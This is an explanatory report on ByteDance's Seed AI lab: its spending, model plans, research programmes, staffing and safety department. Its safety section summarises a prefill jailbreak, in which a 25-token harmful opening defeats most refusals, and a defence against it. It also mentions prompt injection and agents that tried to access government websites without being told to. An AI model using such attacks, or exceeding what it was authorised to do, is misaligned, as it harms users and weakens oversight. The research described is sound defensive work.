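Reported figures for the budget vary. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May 2026 that ByteDance had increased its planned capital spending for the year and was giving a larger share to Chinese chips. Bloomberg reported the same month that managers were considering $70 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2027. 邓 and 张 describe the $100 billion figure as four times the 2025 level, which implies about $25 billion in 2025. In August, 雷峰网 still put 2026 spending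 on AI infrastructure at more than 200 billion yuan, or about $29 billion. This lower figure may come from an older plan or leave out some kinds of spending. ByteDance has not confirmed any of these figures.

In September unnamed sources said that ByteDance had obtained a $29.6 billion loan after first seeking $20 billion, though the banks had not yet signed, according to 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026). The loan was for general corporate purposes, so it is unclear how much will reach Seed. The same article puts the combined 2026 spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at up to $725 billion. Even if ByteDance spent $70 billion, it would be well below their average. ByteDance can afford the effort for now. Its net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose by around 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s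 First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

Reports of the next model's size differ by a factor of two. In early August LatePost reported that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. DoNews says Xiang Liang and Shen Ke (沈科) lead the work on it and that Zhang wanted a focus on programming. The Financial Times put the figure at about 10 trillion. The Next Web calculates in *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier* that this would be more than three times the size of Kimi K3. It would also be somewhat larger than Anthropic's Mythos 5, which industry estimates put at about 8 trillion.

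Accounts of the Financial Times's reporting also disagree about how far the project has progressed. 雷峰网 describes a project at an early exploratory stage that ByteDance might never release, whereas Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* reports that it is already in pre-training, which usually takes three to six months. In his December speech, Zhu confirmed that the next model will be larger but gave no number.

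### Seed Edge

ByteDance launched Seed Edge on 23 January 2025 for research that might not pay off for years. ByteDance Seed's *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (2025) set out five directions:

1. Better reasoning, including reinforcement learning with as much computing power as pre-training uses.
2. Better perception, with models that learn about the world from raw images and sound as well as from language.
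3. Model designs that fit the next generation of chips.
4. New ways of learning, including alternatives to predicting the next token and to back-propagation, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters.
5. The next kind of scaling, after larger pre-training runs and longer thinking at the time of answering.

The programme's current page, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Edge*, lists four research topics. The first three of the earlier five remain, and a new one on agents has replaced the last two. Some of the work on learning seems to have moved under reasoning, which now covers memory and learning during use. Still, agents are much closer to products than a replacement for back-propagation would be, and the programme as described has become a little less adventurous.

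Researchers in Seed Edge get computing power project by project, separately from the rest of Seed. They have no half-yearly reviews or OKRs ("objectives and key results", the targets many technology companies set for staff). Zhu said Seed abolished both there to protect long-term work.

Seed Edge's best-known results are Ouro and EdgeBench. Ouro is a set of four small language models that Seed released in October 2025. An ordinary model passes each piece of text through its layers once, while Ouro passes it through the same layers several times. This lets Ouro do more computation without the extra memory that more parameters would need, and do some of its reasoning internally before it writes anything. About a year later, the idea drew more attention after reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a similar design. Seed Edge was building on earlier work on such loops at Seed, which Zhu dated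 to 2024.

EdgeBench, from July 2026, is a set of very long tests of how well AI agents learn from experience in realistic environments. Seed found that the agents' progress follows an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. Zhu called this a new scaling law, meaning a regular relation between what goes into a system and how well it performs. Such a curve eventually flattens, so the finding also suggests a limit to how much an agent can improve at a given task through experience alone.

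July also brought a related scheme, the Seed STEM Fellows Program, which invites 100 scientists to work with Seed on real research problems.

### Top Seed, pay and departures

Seed recruits researchers straight from university through Top Seed, which began in May 2024. It offers permanent jobs to new PhD graduates and research internships to students. In its *Top Seed Talent Program*, ByteDance Seed asks for strong papers or open-source work but promises to give equal weight to potential. Interns can choose their own topics, work remotely and use the same resources as permanent staff. ByteDance sends applicants interested in AI safety to a different scheme, Soaring Star.

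The recruits have done important work. One built Multi-SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix 1,632 real software bugs in seven programming languages. Another was first author of UltraMem, a model design that runs two to six times as fast as the usual "mixture of experts" type, in which only part of the model processes each token. An intern led the development of VeRL, one of the main achievements Zhu listed in December. Another was co-first author of COMET, a technique that has saved ByteDance millions of hours of chip time. These examples come from a recruitment page, which features the successes, but Qin Yujia's rise from Top Seed recruit to department head in two years supports the claim that Seed gives young researchers real responsibility.

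ByteDance says it pays Top Seed interns far more than the industry average but gives no figures. The best-documented high salary is that of Guo Daya, an experienced researcher whom ByteDance hired from DeepSeek. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a LatePost report that he could earn an average of 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options.

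Competitors pay well too. In April 2026 DoNews summarised a report that more than 70 people had left Seed within about a year, 30 of them for AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent. Former ByteDance employees had also founded more than 30 AI companies that had raised money. If Seed had about 1,000 people at the time, 70 departures would be around 7% of the team, not a high rate for a technology company. The loss of seven senior researchers in 2025, some of them to Meta and Apple, matters more than the total because they were harder to replace than most. Seed's separate "Doubao shares" give the remaining staff a financial reason to stay, but Zhou Chang and Huang Wenhao left anyway.

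## Safety statements and commitments, and what outsiders can check

ByteDance researchers had published on AI safety for three years before Seed created a department for it in October 2026. The department has broad responsibilities, and its head reports to Wu Yonghui. But ByteDance has not said whether the department can hold back a model, and outsiders have little evidence to judge by. ByteDance's cloud business has signed a set of Chinese safety commitments, but the best-known independent safety ratings apparently do not cover the company.

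### Safety research before October 2026

Seed's earlier safety team, Responsible AI, reportedly dates from 2021 and came from AI Lab. At least one person outside that team worked on alignment. An older ByteDance recruitment page introduces Wanjun, a researcher on the language-model team whose subjects included "super alignment", the problem of controlling models more capable than the people who oversee them.

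Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, showed how to train a model to stop giving harmful answers. Training normally makes a model more likely to produce the example text. The researchers, who gave their affiliation as ByteDance Research in San Jose, reversed that adjustment for a set of harmful answers. They needed only bad examples, which users and testers can easily supply. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also needs good answers, often written by people. They report better alignment than the usual method achieved, with 2% of its computing time.

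After about 1,000 batches of unlearning, a small test model answered harmful questions with blank space instead of a polite refusal. Reversed training alone also ruined its answers to ordinary questions, so the method also needs normal text to preserve what the model should keep. Yao and colleagues recommend it mainly to developers with few resources who want to stop harmful output first and work on helpfulness later.

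Xiaojun Xu, one of the three, also worked on *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025), a Seed paper about a different weakness. Most models learn to refuse at the start of an answer. If an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer, the model usually continues it. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that an opening of 25 tokens could cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%.

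Their remedy is to interrupt the answer at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Models have learned to refuse right after that marker, so inserting it often makes them refuse partway through an answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening. With the marker, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. A second version applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the marker and stops the answer if the classifier detects harm. Its refusal rates were near 100% on open models with harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens, and it rarely blocked harmless requests.

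Zhang and colleagues tested models from Meta, Google, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, but none from Seed. The results show that Seed's researchers understand the weakness well, but not how well Doubao resists it.

ByteDance's hiring reflected a division between safety and model research. In the 2025–26 recruitment round, ByteDance Seed still sent applicants interested in AI safety to Soaring Star instead of Top Seed. Within a year, Seed was recruiting safety researchers itself.

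### Yan Lin's department

On 13 October 2026 The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-backed newspaper, reported an internal email announcing a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin (严林) leads it and reports to Wu. Its staff come from Responsible AI and part of the Chat team, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). ByteDance has not published how many people came from each team or how they divide the work. The first news reports did not describe Yan's earlier career.

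The department writes specifications for how models should behave, trains models to follow them, builds safety evaluations, develops protective systems, and monitors risks. The last two tasks continue after release, when users may attack a model or find it behaving in ways its developers did not expect.

The email singled out two dangers: that agents might exceed what the user authorised, and that a model might help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An agent that misunderstands a request may change files or send data to the wrong place, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer. An agent can also follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page or an email. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), the email also promised more open collaboration with research institutions and third-party evaluators,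 though the reports don't name any evaluator.

Seed2.1, released in June, can act as an agent, using software tools and carrying out multi-step tasks. It already runs in Doubao and in ByteDance's programming tool, TRAE. *国内首家，字节Seed设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026), from the technology site IT之家, reports the announcement alongside recent incidents abroad. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unexpected behaviour by its agents, and on 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to access US government websites without being told to.

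In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued guidance on agents, as Zheng Jiayi (郑嘉意) of the financial news site Wallstreetcn explains in *字节Seed单设安全部门* (2026). The guidance says users must be able to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say on them, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation. It also calls for attack detection and third-party testing. Zheng notes that these requirements overlap with the new department's tasks but doesn't think regulation alone explains the department's creation. That seems right, since the email also covers weapons risks, and Seed has a commercial reason to make agents reliable, as companies are unlikely to connect an agent to their internal systems if they can't control what it does there.

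Seed made the same commercial argument in public the next day, when it advertised for 10 researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. Safety, according to its recruitment post, now helps to determine whether a model can be deployed at scale. 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) gives the most detail on the planned research:

- **Foundations:** rules for model behaviour, a scientific system of evaluation, and models that are better at recognising and resisting risks.
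- **Continual improvement:** safety training at every stage from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with models automatically attacking and defending against one another.
- **Unknown risks:** training that carries over to situations nobody anticipated, along with ways to detect a new problem, block it and trace its cause.

Seed promised the department computing power and other resources comparable to those of teams doing frontier-model research, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). This could be the most important promise, because safety training at every stage uses the same scarce chips as ordinary training. But Seed gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept this promise. Ten researchers would add about 1% to a team of roughly 1,000. The notice on Seed's recruitment page invites applicants to advance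 "model capabilities and safety in tandem".

### Was it the first in China?

Many reports repeated that Seed was the first frontier AI laboratory in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department. They all seem to rely on The Paper. AsiaOne and Yicai Global credit the newspaper, while IT之家 cites Sina Tech for nearly identical wording published the same day. A short item by 第一财经 gives the other main facts but omits this claim.

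The Paper's explanation, relayed by DoNews, was that Chinese model developers had mostly put safety and alignment work inside company-wide compliance systems. That is plausible, and it fits ByteDance's decision to recruit safety researchers outside Top Seed. However, the articles do not compare Seed with other Chinese laboratories individually.

The claim also depends heavily on the word "separate". Seed may well be the first Chinese laboratory to give safety its own department, directly under the head of model research, but it was not the first to employ people to work on safety. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, had already signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The first commitment is to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and to establish specialised teams that assess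 risks. Seed itself already had Responsible AI.

### Whether the department can stop a release

On the day of the announcement, Zheng pointed out that ByteDance had not disclosed whether the department would take part in pre-release reviews, or whether it could demand further tests or suspend a feature. Zheng wanted ByteDance to explain which models and products the evaluations cover, how outside tests affect releases, and what happens when testers find a dangerous capability. As a comparison, Zheng cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links levels of capability to the protections a model must have.

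Yan's position in the organisation does not settle the question. Yan reports to Wu, which gives Yan direct access to the person in charge of Seed's models. But Wu is under pressure to catch up with foreign competitors, and so has reasons to release a model that Yan might want to delay. Wu also lacks authority over some decisions. Another unit, Flow, runs the Doubao app, so Seed's safety staff would have to persuade Flow's managers to act on a warning. Seed has more control over the models that businesses rent through Volcano Ark, because it took over the platform's development in November.

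Safety was not a main theme when Zhu Wenjia presented Seed's research plans in December, seven weeks after the announcement. 邓 and 张 summarized the speech in 25 points, none of them about safety or alignment. The risks in their summary are business risks, such as falling behind after refusing to distil. They may have left out a passing remark, but they are unlikely to have left out a major topic.

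One of the 25 points does affect safety. Zhu expects models to do more of their thinking internally. If they do, Yan's job will become harder, because reading a model's reasoning is one way safety staff can notice that an agent plans to do something it shouldn't. The department will then need methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

### What ByteDance has signed

ByteDance was not among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer on the list. The organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, and Carnegie cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also lists organisations added by February 2025.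 ByteDance has not announced that it joined the commitments.

The Chinese commitments of December 2024 cover part of ByteDance. Beijing Volcano Engine Technology was one of the 17 signatories, and its signature matters in practice because the company rents out Seed's models. Neither Seed nor ByteDance's parent company is on the list.

Signatories promise to have specialists attack their models in tests before each release or update. They also agree to protect training data, secure their infrastructure and research the risks of AI agents. Companies should disclose how they manage safety and explain a model's limitations and potential risks in its documentation or service agreements, which would help outsiders in particular. The text contains no deadlines or penalties, and it doesn't require anyone to stop a release after a bad test result. The public can hold Volcano Engine to these good practices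 if the company publishes enough to show whether it follows them.

ByteDance has also made a narrower promise about consumer protection. In December 2025 Douyin and seven other Chinese platforms signed a pledge with Beijing's consumer association, according to MLex's *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps* (2025). A three-month investigation had found undisclosed AI-generated hosts and misleading marketing. The pledge concerns how platforms use AI to sell things, which is very different from the weapons risks in Yan's remit.

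A frontier risk framework would connect promises like these to decisions by setting out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for, what results would worry it, and what it would then do. The October reports on Yan's department mention no published framework from ByteDance, and the mechanisms Zheng found missing are ones such a framework would normally include.

### Model reports and outside ratings

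In 2026, Seed introduced its models mainly by describing what they could do, although its technical reports are the natural place to publish safety test results. The *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) opens with the need for models that can use tools and act over several steps. *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) begins with productivity and users' wish for more reliable answers. The abstract of the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) describes an evaluation system built around users' needs and does not mention safety.

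These openings show what Seed wants readers to notice first. They are weak evidence about its testing, because developers often put safety results near the end of a long report, and some tests of weapons knowledge are too sensitive to publish in full. But an outsider who wants to know whether Volcano Engine is keeping its promise to document risks can check the reports for which dangers the testers examined, who ran the tests, and whether a result changed or delayed the model.

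Independent ratings could fill part of the gap, but the best known, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), did not include ByteDance in its December 2025 edition. The institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, recruits experts to grade leading developers. Three of the eight companies they graded were Chinese. Z.ai, as Zhipu is known abroad, and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba Cloud got a D-minus. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C-plus.

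ByteDance is probably also missing from the next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The index grades nine companies. The institute's web scorecard names eight of them, including Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek but not ByteDance, so ByteDance could only be the unnamed ninth. Grades were poor across the industry. In existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival, six of the nine companies failed and none scored above a D-plus.

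The missing grade means that ByteDance has had less of this kind of scrutiny than DeepSeek or Zhipu, but it isn't evidence for or against ByteDance's models. The Artificial Analysis rankings help check claims about ability, but they don't test whether an agent will stay within its instructions.

Outsiders can test the safeguards on Seedance themselves, which they can't do with a promise about computing power or a private safety review. ByteDance promised stronger protections after a copyright dispute over Seedance 2.0, and later brought the model to paying users of its video editor CapCut in Southeast Asia, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Anyone with access can ask for a famous film character and see whether the system refuses. Film studios and journalists can repeat the test without the company's help, though a few attempts won't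 show how often the filters fail, and ByteDance could change the filters at any time.
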